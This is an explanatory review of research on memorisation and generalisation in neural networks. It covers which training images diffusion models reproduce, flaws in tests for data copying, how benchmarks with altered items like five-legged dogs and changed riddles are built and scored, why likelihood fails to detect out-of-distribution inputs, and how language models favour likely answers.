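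When the influence exceeded 40 percentage points, the two pictures in a pair were almost always near-duplicates or came from the same series of photographs. More than 80% of the pairs had a weaker influence, and most of those were different photographs that looked alike. The networks memorised 18,099 CIFAR-100 training pictures by the threshold Feldman and Zhang used for pairs, but there were only 1,015 pairs, so at least 94% of the memorised pictures did not clearly help with any test picture. A larger test set would have contained more test pictures similar to the memorised ones, but Feldman's argument also implies that a good learner memorises many examples that never help it.

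### From labels to whole examples

Feldman's theorem concerns classifiers, which only need to remember a label, so it doesn't imply that a generative model will store whole texts or pictures. *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2021) comes closer to the generative case with a simplified version of next-token prediction, as well as a task in which the learner sorts strings of zeros and ones into clusters.

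The clusters show why storing a label may not be enough. Each cluster fixes the digits at certain positions and leaves the rest random. One string doesn't show which digits are fixed, so a learner that discards some may lose the ones it needs to recognise the next member. Similarly, someone with a single photograph of an otterhound can't tell whether the shaggy coat or the red collar is typical of the breed. Brown and colleagues prove that in such tasks any learner with near-optimal accuracy must encode a large part of the information in its training data, including irrelevant details. With more examples from each cluster, a learner could identify which digits matter, and a much smaller model would be enough.

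The proof assumes that a learner can infer nothing about one subpopulation from another, which Brown and colleagues call a significant simplification for language and images. An otterhound shares most of its features with a Labrador, so a model trained on Labradors can partly infer that an otterhound's collar is removable. The theorem also concerns how much information a model contains, and a model can contain a training example without producing it, so only experiments can show what generative models reproduce.

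### Which examples do image generators reproduce first?

Two experiments from 2026 seem to have opposite results. In *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples*, Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion models on artificial strings of 16 symbols. The strings followed a hierarchy of rules in which each symbol expanded into two at the next level, much as a scene consists of objects and objects of parts. At one level, some rules were used much more often than others, so the researchers could calculate exactly how typical each string was. They trained on 20,000 of the roughly 6.4 billion strings that the rules allowed, with no repeats.

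At intervals during training, the researchers drew 100,000 samples from each model and recorded when each training string first appeared among them. The models first learned the rules and produced new strings that followed them. Later they began to reproduce training strings, and those made of common parts tended to appear earlier. Duplication can't explain this, because the training data contained no duplicates.

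Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues trained a model on 10,000 photographs of celebrities labelled for 40 attributes, such as "bald" or "wearing lipstick", and used the labels to estimate how typical each photograph was. The model again reproduced typical photographs earlier than atypical ones.

Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues also found a stage of training in which models overproduce common features, and they call its output "slop". When the models began to copy the artificial strings, they used the most frequent rules too often and the rarer rules too rarely. With the celebrity pictures, this stage came after the model had learned to generate good faces but before it had memorised many of the training pictures. The researchers suspect that storing examples took up capacity that the network had been using for rare rules. The effect was weaker in larger networks, which have capacity to spare.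 Stopping training when the loss on held-out data began to rise generally avoided the problem, but stopping slightly too late did not.

López Amado, Fumero and Locatello (2026), in *From Modes to Memories*, planted unusual images in a training set. They began with 10,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and added images from four sources: more CIFAR-10 pictures, pictures of other kinds of object, photographed house numbers, and handwritten digits in artificial colours. They trained two models and planted different images in each, with between one and 32 copies of each image. They kept another 100 images from each source out of both training sets for comparison.

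They then looked for the planted images in two ways. First, they drew 100,000 samples from each model and searched for near-copies. Second, they gave the model an image, used it to remove noise of a certain strength, fed the result back in, and repeated this up to a fixed number of times. The model has a separate memory of the image at that noise level if the image stays in place rather than drifting away. López Amado and colleagues call the highest noise level at which an image stays in place its critical scale. They counted a planted image as detected if its critical scale exceeded that of 95% of the comparison images from the same source.

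Near-copies of an image appeared among the samples only when the training set held about eight copies of it, whatever its source. The critical scale was more sensitive for unusual images. It detected the coloured digits after one copy and the house numbers after four, but the ordinary photographs only after eight. It also flagged 88.2% of the planted digits that never appeared in the samples.

López Amado and colleagues have a theory for why unusual images leave a trace so easily. They consider an ideal model and an image that makes up a small share θ of the training data, with its only neighbour at distance d. The critical scale is then roughly

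$$\sigma_c \approx \frac{d}{\sqrt{2\log(1/\theta)}}$$

The critical scale doubles when the distance doubles, but rises by only about 4% when the number of copies doubles from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000. The model can keep an isolated image separate because there is so much empty space around it, while an ordinary photograph soon blends into nearby pictures.

The two results are largely compatible, because retaining an image is different from generating it. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues recorded when a string first appeared among a model's samples, which depends on how much probability the model gives it. López Amado and colleagues showed that a model can retain an odd image while giving it so little probability that 100,000 samples don't include it. So typical examples could appear first in a model's output even if the model had already stored some strange ones.

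Some disagreement remains between the two studies. If typical pictures are easier to reproduce, ordinary photographs should have appeared in López Amado and colleagues' samples after fewer copies than coloured digits did, but they didn't. However, the experiment used only six images for each source and number of copies, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference. "Rare" also means different things in the two studies. A rare string in the artificial language obeys the same rules as the others, like an otterhound among dogs, whereas a coloured digit among photographs of animals and vehicles is a different kind of image. The digits are also simple, and Ross and colleagues list low complexity among the known causes of memorisation, so simplicity may explain part of the effect. Measuring the critical scale of the rare strings would help to resolve the disagreement.

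The evidence on language models is different again. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues cite several studies that found rare or atypical texts over-represented among memorised passages. They leave open whether models that predict the next token share the preference for typical examples.

Prompts complicate things further, because both experiments drew samples without describing the target image. Ross and colleagues prove that adding a prompt can never increase the number of ways a correct image can vary, and a very specific prompt can greatly reduce it. An image that almost never appears in random samples may therefore still appear when a user asks for it by name.

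### False alarms in tests for copying

A model that overproduces typical images can appear to copy its training data even if it has copied nothing. *The Null Is the Hard Part* demonstrates this with a standard test for data copying. The test measures how far each generated image is from the nearest training image, and does the same for held-out images. If the generated images are closer, the test reports copying.

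The test can wrongly flag typical images as copies because they are close to most other images. In a simulation, the researchers drew both training and held-out data from the same bell curve in ten dimensions. Their "generator" drew from a narrower bell curve with the same centre and never had access to the training data. The test still gave a score of −9.8, and a score below about −1.6 normally counts as evidence of copying. A better procedure is to shuffle the labels "training" and "held-out" many times and check whether the generated images are closer to the real training set than to the shuffled ones. This gave a p-value of 0.91, which is no evidence of copying.

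The researchers repeated the comparison on 24 small image generators that reproduced essentially none of their training images. The standard test flagged 10 of them. Another measure, the share of generated images whose nearest real image comes from the training set, flagged 7 even with the shuffling procedure. Those seven models depended on their particular training images but had not reproduced any, so the measure had detected overfitting rather than copying. A simple count of near-duplicates flagged none of the 24 but still caught all four models that did copy.

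Tests for memorisation of single images can also give false positives. One test generates pictures from a photograph's caption and checks whether they resemble that photograph more than they resemble random ones. But a caption describes its photograph, so a picture generated from "a red bicycle against a white wall" will resemble the original whether or not the model has stored it. Applied to Stable Diffusion, this test wrongly flagged 596 of 2,365 comparison photographs that the model was not known to have memorised. Another test, which compared each photograph's resemblance score with the scores of other photographs under their own captions, confirmed memorisation for 36 of 61 images that an earlier benchmark had identified.

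A test can also miss copying if it checks for the wrong thing. The researchers confirmed no cases in which Stable Diffusion 2 reproduced the exact photograph that belonged to a prompt, although 1,184 of 1,576 generated pictures copied some photograph on their list. When they checked for the template shared by a family of near-identical photographs, 189 of 197 prompts gave a positive result.

The experiments on typical and unusual examples avoid the worst of these problems. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues counted exact matches in their artificial language, and López Amado and colleagues compared planted images with others from the same source. Claims that a generator "copies" because its output is close to its training data are more doubtful.

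### Benign overfitting

*Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning*, an essay in the newsletter Infinite Faculty, argues that a model can memorise training data and still learn general rules. It starts from the well-known puzzle that networks which generalise well on ordinary photographs can also memorise the same photographs with completely random labels. These networks evidently have enough capacity to memorise everything, yet they also learn the pattern when the data contain one.

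The essay's main explanation is that networks learn shared structure faster. Every picture of a dog trains the network to recognise fur and muzzles, whereas only one picture trains it to remember a particular wrong label. The network therefore learns the general rule before it memorises the exceptions.

In benign overfitting, a model fits the errors in its training data but still predicts well on nearly all new inputs. Suppose that 1,000 measurements lie on a straight line, except for 50 faulty ones. A curve can fit them all by following the line and leaving it only for a narrow spike at each faulty measurement. If each spike covers a hundred-thousandth of the range, a new input lands on one only 0.05% of the time. Everywhere else, the curve predicts as well as the line. Ordinary overfitting instead bends the whole curve towards the faulty points.

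Memorisation can even protect a general rule. Penguins differ from other birds in many ways, so a model that used one rule for both penguins and sparrows would do worse on sparrows. Storing the penguin separately leaves the rule for other birds intact. This benefit goes beyond the results on benign overfitting, which show only that memorising can be harmless. Feldman points out that in the settings where theorists have proved overfitting benign, some learner that doesn't memorise does just as well, so those results can't explain why the best classifiers memorise so much.

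The essay applies the same idea to altered riddles. If someone removes the trick from a riddle and a language model still gives the familiar answer, the model has clearly overfitted, but the damage may be limited to problems that sound like well-known riddles. This is plausible, and it fits well with Fascendini and colleagues' finding that models closer to reciting a riddle were more often wrong about its altered version. It also means that failing altered riddles is weak evidence about how a model reasons elsewhere.

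But "benign" describes the average case, and it only holds if the affected neighbourhoods are small. The neighbourhood of one odd riddle is small, but that of "dogs have four legs" contains every picture that looks like a dog. The misleading answer in this case comes from a general pattern that millions of pictures support, not from a spike around a stored example. In the essay's account of learning speed, a network that can solve a task in several ways tends to use the one it learns fastest. Linking dogs with the number four may well be faster to learn than finding and counting legs, but counting also works for chairs, wheels and fingers, so the theory doesn't predict which method the network will use.

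### Stored exceptions and unseen ones

Suppose a training set contains one photograph of a three-legged greyhound. A model that memorises it will do better on other photographs of that greyhound, and perhaps on other three-legged greyhounds in similar poses. Feldman and Zhang's results give little reason to expect more. When they removed memorised pictures from the training data, they found that nearly all the benefit of those pictures had gone to close neighbours. The photograph is unlikely to help with a five-legged dog, whose closest neighbours in the training data are ordinary four-legged dogs.

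Storing more exceptions cannot fully solve this. In Feldman's calculation with Zipf's law, the best possible learner memorises every example and still gets about 15% of new inputs wrong. All of those errors come from the missing mass, the subpopulations that its training data left out. For these inputs it can only give the most probable answer, which for an animal that looks like a dog is four legs. Pictures that break this pattern are so rare that training for average accuracy does little to correct that answer.

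Feldman's learner has to guess because, by assumption, nothing it has seen reveals the right answer. The picture of the five-legged dog shows the answer, so a model that had learned to count legs would get it right without having stored a similar example. A correct answer about the three-legged greyhound could come from counting or from memory. An exception that the model has never seen is much harder to get right from memory, so it gives better evidence of whether the model can count.

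## How a probe is built and what a failure shows

A model that answers "four" when asked how many legs a five-legged dog has may be repeating the most common answer in its training data. It may also be bad at counting or have misunderstood the question, or the extra leg may be hard to see. Researchers try to rule out these other explanations by building the test carefully and recording which wrong answer the model gives.

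### From a familiar item to an altered one

Vo and colleagues built VLMBias, a collection of altered pictures that includes the animals with an extra leg. Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) built *CounterCount* from 554 pairs, each matching a familiar picture with a minimally altered version that has a different correct answer.

Researchers begin by choosing a familiar item with one well-known answer, called the canonical answer, and then alter the item so that this answer is wrong. Small numbers work best because models count less accurately as the number of objects grows. A mistake about a centipede's legs would therefore reveal very little about memorisation.

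Researchers then check that the model answers correctly about the unaltered item, as Vo and colleagues did with 132 questions about 66 ordinary pictures. Without this check, a wrong answer about an altered Adidas logo might only mean that the model had never learned the logo. But passing the check doesn't show that a model can count, because a memorised answer is enough to pass.

The next step is to make the smallest edit that changes the correct answer. Alzahrani and colleagues had an image generator make an ordinary picture, such as a cat with one tail, and then add two tails while keeping the viewpoint, lighting and background. If the background had also changed, that might explain a wrong answer. If the edit didn't change the correct answer, a model that overlooked it would still be right. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, for example, two equal circles look unequal because of the circles around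 them. Vo and colleagues drew versions in which the two circles really are unequal, so a model that repeats the textbook answer, that they are equal, gets them wrong.

Researchers then check that the altered item is clear to people. Vo and colleagues reviewed their pictures by hand and rejected debatable ones, which left 91 of the original 100 animals. Alzahrani and colleagues showed each picture to 25 people for a few seconds and took the majority answer, which was right for 98.9% of the ordinary pictures and 97.5% of the altered ones.

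A majority vote hides many individual mistakes. If each person independently had a 70% chance of being right, a majority of 25 would be right about 98% of the time. The vote shows that the pictures are clear, but it makes people look more accurate than they would if each answer were scored separately, as the models' answers were.

Finally, researchers check that the altered item is absent from the training data, which is often the hardest part, and score the answers.

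### Scoring the wrong answers

The simplest measure is the accuracy drop, which is accuracy on the familiar items minus accuracy on the altered ones. It shows that the edit caused trouble but not what kind. The bias rate is the share of all responses to altered items that give the canonical answer. Dividing it by the share of responses that are wrong gives the share of errors that are canonical:

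$$\text{canonical share of errors} = \frac{\text{bias rate}}{1-\text{accuracy on altered items}}$$

Consider two imaginary models that are equally accurate on both kinds of picture:

| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy on familiar pictures | 98% | 98% |
| Accuracy on altered pictures | 50% | 50% |
| Accuracy drop | 48 points | 48 points |
| Bias rate | 45% | 10% |
| Other wrong answers | 5% | 40% |
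| Canonical share of errors | 90% | 20% |

When Model A miscounts the legs of a five-legged dog, it usually answers "four", as one would expect if it had relied on a familiar pattern. Model B's wrong answers vary widely, so it probably has trouble counting. It may have answered correctly about the familiar pictures only because it had learned the usual answers.

It is best to report both the bias rate and the canonical share, because the share alone can mislead. A model that answers correctly for 96% of altered pictures and gives the canonical answer for 3% has a canonical share of 75%, which sounds alarming, but a bias rate of only 3%.

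The canonical share also needs a baseline, because some errors will be canonical by chance. Alzahrani and colleagues offered four possible answers in their main test, so a model that picked wrong answers at random would choose the canonical one a third of the time. Averaged over 16 models, 39.1% of responses were canonical and 11.4% were wrong in some other way, so the canonical share of errors was 77%, far above a third. When the models wrote their own numbers instead, 46.8% of responses were correct and 39.3% were canonical. The canonical share was still 74%, so the list of options can't have caused the effect.

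The baseline share of canonical errors is higher when an edit changes a count by only one. If a model miscounts the legs of a five-legged dog by one, it will answer "four" or "six", so about half its errors will be canonical even if it recalls nothing about dogs. The share will be higher still if the model tends to undercount. Adding two or three legs instead of one makes it easier to distinguish the canonical answer from a near miss.

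The margin of error also depends on the number of independent items. VLMBias has 273 pictures of animals, made up of 91 animals at three sizes each, and a model that fails on a small picture of a five-legged horse will probably fail on a large one. With 91 independent items and an accuracy near 50%, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points. Treating all 273 pictures as independent would wrongly reduce it to about 6.

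### Checking that an item is new

If the developer has published the training data, researchers can search its text for the altered wording. For pictures, they can search the captions for phrases such as "five-legged dog", or look through the most similar images, as the CLIP researchers did for handwritten digits. A search can miss a paraphrase, a translation or a picture with an unhelpful caption, so finding nothing makes it likely that an item is new but doesn't prove it.

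A more systematic check is an overlap count, which breaks a test item into short runs of words and counts how many also appear in the training data. Minimal edits make this count misleading. A riddle of 30 words contains 23 runs of eight words. If someone changes one word in the middle, only eight of those runs contain the changed word, so the other 15, or 65%, will still match any copy of the original riddle. The altered riddle would therefore seem to be in the training data, even if nobody had written it before. Counting only the runs that include the edit is more informative.

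When the training data are secret, researchers have to write new items. Vo and colleagues invented grids in which the number of circles or tally marks per cell rises from one at the edge to a maximum in the centre, except in one cell that breaks the pattern. These grids did not exist before the study, so a model that gets the odd cell wrong can't be recalling a particular grid. Vo and colleagues attribute such errors to the surrounding pattern. The five-legged dog tests a different habit, because its misleading expectation comes from training.

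A newly made test item can still be of a kind that already exists. A picture of a three-legged chicken may be new, but the web may already contain dozens of others like it. It is safer to claim that altered items are much rarer in the training data than familiar ones, not that they are absent.

### Why the model's own likelihood is a poor guide

Using the model itself to identify new items might seem easier. Training raises the likelihood, p_φ(x), that the model assigns to the training examples, so one might expect a low likelihood to mark an item as new. Researchers proposed using generative models this way as early as the 1990s.

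Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that likelihood can fail badly as a test of whether an image resembles a model's training data. They trained Glow, an image generator that can calculate likelihoods exactly, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. They then measured the likelihood it assigned to photographs of house numbers. Researchers usually report such results in bits per dimension, roughly the number of bits needed to encode each number in a picture, so a lower figure means a higher likelihood. Held-out CIFAR-10 pictures came to 3.464 bits and house numbers to 2.389. Each picture consists of 3,072 numbers, so the house numbers took about 3,300 fewer bits per picture, even though Glow had been trained only on CIFAR-10.

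The problem also appeared in two other types of generator. It lasted throughout training, and averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained models made almost no difference. However, a model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 pictures a higher likelihood.

Nalisnick and colleagues explain that house numbers "sit inside" CIFAR-10. The two sets have similar average colours, but the house numbers vary less around those averages. A bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1 shows why this raises the likelihood. Apart from a constant, the log density at x is −x²/2, so its average over a dataset with mean 0 and variance v is −v/2. This average is −0.5 for data like the training data, with variance 1, and rises to −0.125 for data with variance 0.25, because more of the points lie near the peak. Over 3,072 dimensions, the difference of 0.375 adds up to about 1,150.

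For real generators, they approximate the difference in average log likelihood between a new dataset q and the training data p* as

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p_\phi(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{p^*}[\log p_\phi(x)] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}\!\left\{\nabla^2\log p_\phi(x_0)\,(\Sigma_q-\Sigma_{p^*})\right\}$$

Here x₀ is the average picture, which they assume is the same for both datasets, ∇² measures how sharply the log likelihood curves there, and each Σ measures how much a dataset varies around x₀. Where the curve bends downwards, as at the top of a hill, a dataset that varies less has a higher likelihood. The approximation is crude, and they worked it out in full only for a simplified version of Glow. But it correctly predicts that fading pictures towards grey raises their likelihood. Pictures of a single colour had the highest likelihood, at 0.589 bits per dimension.

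*Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) gives a related reason for models like Glow. These models learn how neighbouring pixels are related, and much of what they learn applies to any picture. The likelihood of a picture of a five-legged dog therefore probably depends far more on the grass and the sky than on the fifth leg. If the background is plain, the picture may well get a higher likelihood than an ordinary photograph of a dog in a crowded street.

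### The typical-set reply and its limits

Nalisnick and colleagues later proposed a way to save the method. An input can have a very high likelihood and still be something the model would practically never produce. For example, if a coin that lands heads 60% of the time is tossed 1,000 times, the most probable single sequence is all heads, about 10^70 times as probable as any one sequence with 600 heads. Yet all heads will practically never occur, because the sequences with roughly 600 heads are so numerous that together they have nearly all the probability. Those sequences form the typical set.

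In a bell curve with many dimensions, the density is highest at the centre, but samples lie at a distance of about √d from it, where d is the number of dimensions. For 3,072 dimensions, this distance is about 55, and practically every sample falls between 53 and 58. The Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 gave house numbers a high likelihood but never produced anything like one. This would make sense if house numbers lay outside the model's typical set, the region where nearly all its samples fall.

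Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, therefore look for likelihoods that are unusual in either direction. They accept a batch of M inputs as typical if

$$\left|\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}-\log p_\phi(x_m)-H\right|\le\varepsilon$$

where H is the average of −log p_φ(x) over the training data and ε is a tolerance set with held-out examples. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, this test flagged 42% of house-number batches when each batch held two pictures, and all of them when each held ten. It wrongly flagged about 1% of CIFAR-10 batches.

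The test doesn't work when unfamiliar pictures have ordinary likelihoods. One model, trained on pictures of clothing, gave letters in various fonts almost the same range of likelihoods as clothing, and the test flagged only 1% of the letter batches even with 25 pictures in each. Glow trained on celebrity faces had the same problem with CIFAR-10.

Newer generators have the same problem. In *The Signal in the Noise*, Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) measured how often a score ranks a random outside picture as more unusual than a random picture from the training source. Guessing would give 50%. With a recent type of generator trained on CIFAR-10, likelihood alone gave 10.5% for house numbers. The typicality test raised this to 79.0%, but reached only 42.1% for celebrity faces. Their method, which runs the generator backwards to turn a picture into noise and checks whether the noise looks random,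 reached 94.6% for house numbers but only 67.1% for faces.

Researchers also disagree about whether the typical set is the right explanation. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, blame errors in the models. Nobody would expect to draw a house number from the source of CIFAR-10, even with infinitely many draws, so a perfect model would give house numbers a likelihood of zero. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, defend the typical-set view, partly because a simple bell curve fitted to the pictures fails in the same way as the neural networks. This shows that the failure isn't peculiar to neural networks, but a bell curve describes photographs very poorly, so we would also expect it to fail if model errors were to blame.

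According to *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024), high likelihood and low probability can go together because a model's density can form a very sharp peak around simple pictures, which vary in few ways. The peak is high but so thin that it contains almost no probability. Zhang (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, argues that there is no paradox, because probability theory does not require density to be lower for unfamiliar data.

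Even a perfect model has a further problem. Le Lan and Dinh (2020) show in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that ranking inputs by density depends partly on an arbitrary choice of how to describe the data. Suppose a machine cuts square tiles with sides anywhere from 0 to 1 metre, all equally likely. If we describe the tiles by side length, small and large ones have the same density, but if we describe them by area, a tile with a side of 0.1 metres has nine times the density of one with a side of 0.9 metres. A density of zero stays zero in any description, which supports Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath's point about house numbers. But this doesn't help with five-legged dogs, because a few of them do appear in photographs and a perfect model would give them some density.

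Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath also prove that no test of this kind can beat guessing against every possible set of outside inputs. Any such test reduces a picture to a score, and there could always be a second collection that contains only some of the pictures with each score but has the same overall spread of scores. The test can't tell the two collections apart. For example, a likelihood test would miss a set of five-legged dogs whose likelihoods match those of ordinary dogs. Researchers therefore have to decide what kind of novelty they care about and check for it directly, in this case by looking for extra legs.

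### Other explanations for a failure

Even if an item is clearly new, a wrong answer doesn't have to come from memorisation.

A model may fail on an altered item simply because the item is harder. To test this, researchers can ask it to count objects that have no usual number, such as sticks or pebbles, matched to the altered item in number, size and overlap. If the model counts five sticks correctly but reports four legs on a five-legged dog, difficulty with counting is a poor explanation. It is also a poor explanation if the share of errors that give the canonical answer is high and well above the baseline.

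Ambiguous wording can lead a model to give the canonical answer even when it has processed the picture correctly. "How many legs does this animal have?" could be a question about dogs in general, or about a real dog whose photograph someone has edited badly. "How many legs are visible in this picture?" is clearer. A question can also suggest the wrong answer. Vo and colleagues criticise earlier tests that put a false statement into a yes-or-no question, because a model that agrees with it may have been misled by the question rather than the picture. Alzahrani and colleagues avoided yes-or-no questions because models tend to answer "yes".

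In text, a model may treat the edit as a typing error. If the cowboy in the riddle rides out on Monday instead of Friday, a helpful reader might assume the writer misremembered the riddle and answer the original. Chatbots often correct users' mistakes silently, and people generally want them to. Researchers can add that the wording is intentional, or make the change in a whole sentence so that it can't be a slip. They can also ask the model to restate the problem before solving it. If it restates the riddle with "Monday" and still answers that the horse is called Friday, it has not corrected a typing error. An altered riddle is a bad test item if people who read it also assume a mistake.

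A limit on answer length can also distort the results. If it cuts off a model's step-by-step working before the conclusion, a carelessly written scoring program may count the answer as wrong or take a number from the middle. Alzahrani and colleagues limited answers in their main test to 128 tokens. When an answer contained several numbers, they used the same model to identify the intended answer. For problems that need more steps, it helps to count unfinished answers separately and repeat the test with a higher limit. Most unfinished answers contain no conclusion, so they lower accuracy without raising the bias rate much.

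Whether the model was allowed to reason matters more. Many recent models can reason at length in writing before they answer, but researchers often switch this off to save time and money. A failure without reasoning shows only how the model does when it answers quickly, and the same model might do much better if it had time to check. Alzahrani and colleagues switched reasoning on for four of their models, with a limit of 16,384 tokens. Average accuracy on the altered pictures rose by only 3.8 percentage points, so a lack of reasoning explains little of the failure, at least for these pictures.

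### When "four" is a sensible answer

A less obvious possibility is that the model has noticed the fifth leg and has good reason to doubt it. Suppose that 1 dog in 10,000 has five legs and that the model's vision miscounts legs 1% of the time, always reading four as five or five as four. Among 10,000 dogs, it will read "five" for the one that really has five legs and for about 100 that have four. Bayes' theorem gives the probability that a reading of "five" is right:

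$$P(\text{five legs}\mid\text{reads five})=\frac{0.0001\times0.99}{0.0001\times0.99+0.9999\times0.01}\approx0.0098$$

This is about 1%, so the model should answer "four". It would be wrong about roughly 100 of the 10,000 dogs if it always relied on its vision, compared with one if it always answered "four". Always answering "four" would therefore make the best use of unreliable evidence, but it would also make the model fail every test with a five-legged dog.

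Here too, the model learned in training that dogs have four legs, but no rule using the same blurry evidence would do better. To call the failure memorisation, one has to show that the evidence was good enough to outweigh what the model expected from training.

In this example, "five" becomes the better answer once the share of five-legged dogs exceeds the rate of miscounting. Researchers can therefore change either number and see whether the model's answer changes as it should.

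| Change to the test | If the model weighs the evidence sensibly | If it recalls the usual answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tell it that half the pictures show five-legged dogs | "Five" is now 99% likely, so it should switch | It keeps answering "four" |
| Use clearer pictures, so that it miscounts only once in 100,000 | "Five" is now 91% likely, so it should switch | It keeps answering "four" |
| Blur everything except the legs | It no longer expects four, so it should answer "five" more often | It no longer recognises a dog, so it should answer "five" more often |

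Blurring the rest of the picture helps show that the familiar subject causes the error, but both explanations predict the same result, so researchers need the other changes to tell them apart. They also need to measure how often the model miscounts when an object has no usual number to expect. They can't infer this from ordinary dogs, because a model that expects four legs will be right about those even if its vision is poor.

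Alzahrani and colleagues tried a version of the first change by telling the models that "some images are digitally altered" and asking them to count only what they saw. Average accuracy on the altered pictures rose from 49.5% to 53.8%. The warning should have had a much larger effect, because a model that miscounts 1% of the time should switch to "five" if it estimates that even one picture in 50 is altered. The small increase is fairly good evidence against the sensible-weighing explanation, but it isn't conclusive. The models may have ignored the warning, or their vision may have been so poor that they were right not to rely on it. For example, a model that miscounts 20% of the time should stick with "four" until more than 20% of the pictures are altered.

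The figure of 1 in 10,000 may also be much too low. People rarely ask how many legs a dog has unless something about the dog is odd, so the relevant frequency is that of five-legged dogs among pictures that prompt this question. But a model may not have learned this. Vo and colleagues note that counting makes up about a tenth of the questions in many standard tests of picture understanding, and most of those pictures are ordinary. If training questions are similar, the model will have learned that when someone asks how many legs a dog has, the answer is nearly always four.

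There is almost no chance of a misreading with text, since the word "Monday" reaches the model exactly as someone typed it. The nearest equivalent to a miscount is a typing error by the user. Researchers can also test for recall more directly in text by checking whether a model can recite the original, as the riddle study mentioned earlier did.

### What a success shows

A correct answer is evidence of a general ability only if the model couldn't have learned that answer from the test. Researchers usually publish their altered items so that others can repeat the work, and developers may then collect them with other web data for training. A later model might answer "five" because it was trained on that picture and its answer.

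Fresh items of the same kind can reveal whether a model's score depends on exposure to the published ones. Suppose a model gets 90% of the published pictures right but only 55% of new ones that people find equally easy. Most of the 35-point difference probably comes from exposure to the published pictures. Researchers can easily make this comparison with program-generated tests, such as the altered flags and game boards in VLMBias, because the program can produce new versions whenever a new model comes out.

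A model can also learn a new shortcut without storing any particular picture. Every altered animal in VLMBias has one extra leg, so a model that always answered with the usual number plus one would get a perfect score without counting. It would also say that an ordinary dog has five legs, so mixing ordinary and altered pictures exposes the shortcut, especially if the edits vary in size and direction and a model gets credit only when it answers correctly for both pictures in a matched pair.

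## Altered puzzles and rare task variants in language models

Researchers have tested language models with altered puzzles and with rare versions of ordinary tasks. The results from 2023 and 2024 describe models that companies have since replaced, but the prediction researchers were testing still helps make sense of newer work.

### Early tests with likely and unlikely answers

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argued that training on next-token prediction (autoregression) should affect how a model performs even on tasks that seem unrelated to it. They expected a model to do better when the correct answer is likely text, and better on a common version of a task than on a rare version of equal difficulty. They expected likely inputs to help too, but less.

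They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks. One was a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the letter a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. In a task like this, a fixed rule determines the answer, so it shouldn't matter how likely the answer is. For GPT-4 it mattered a great deal:

| Task | Favourable condition | Accuracy | Unfavourable condition | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
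| Decode a shift cipher | The answer is a likely sentence | 51% | The answer is an unlikely string of words | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | The answer is a likely sentence | 97% | The answer is an unlikely string of words | 53% |
| Translate into Pig Latin, a children's word game | Common rules | 42% | Rare rules | 23% |
| Encode a shift cipher | The input is a likely sentence | 21% | The input is an unlikely string of words | 11% |

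Bayes' theorem shows how this can happen if the model applies the rule imprecisely. Suppose its attempt at decoding favours the correct sentence over a rival by 20 to 1. If the two sentences are equally common in ordinary text, the correct one has a probability of about 95%. If the rival is 1,000 times as common, the odds become 20 to 1,000 and the probability of the correct sentence drops to about 2%. A program that shifted every letter exactly would rule out the rival, so it would not matter how common each sentence was. The case is similar to that of the model that sensibly answers "four" because its vision is poor, except that here the model's own computation is unreliable.

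GPT-4's mistakes fit this explanation. Text encoded by shifting each letter 13 places is more than 100 times as common on the web as text shifted 12 places. When McCoy and colleagues encoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" with a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded it correctly. With a shift of 12, it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet". The first four words have the right number of letters, but the rest is fluent text with little connection to the input.

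*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from counting. GPT-4 counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when there were 30 and 17% of the time when there were 29, presumably because people write "30" more often. Counting 30 letters is no easier than counting 29, so the 97% doesn't show that GPT-4 could count, since a model that leans towards round numbers will be right whenever the answer is round.

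In these cases the model is relying on what is common in text generally, which doesn't require it to have stored a particular text. This is less specific than repeating the answer to a famous riddle.

OpenAI trained its September 2024 model, o1-preview, to work through a long chain of reasoning before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave it some of the same tasks. It decoded 92% of ciphers when the answers were the most likely sentences and 47% when they were the least likely. Both figures are far above GPT-4's, but the gap between them is 45 percentage points, compared with 38 for GPT-4.

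Rare versions of tasks gave o1-preview much less trouble. It formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters, a much rarer task, with 99.9%. Because scores this high could hide a difference, McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", the model was clearly better at sorting the list alphabetically than in reverse. When decoding shift ciphers, it did about equally well with shifts of 12 and 13 if the sentences were likely, but it did worse with the rarer shift of 12 if they were less likely.

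o1-preview also used far more tokens on the rare versions of the acronym and cipher tasks than on the common ones, even where it was almost equally accurate on both. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the model may favour likely text both when it writes out its steps and when it chooses between lines of reasoning. Letting the model run a short program for the mechanical steps might help, because the program's output doesn't depend on how probable the text is.

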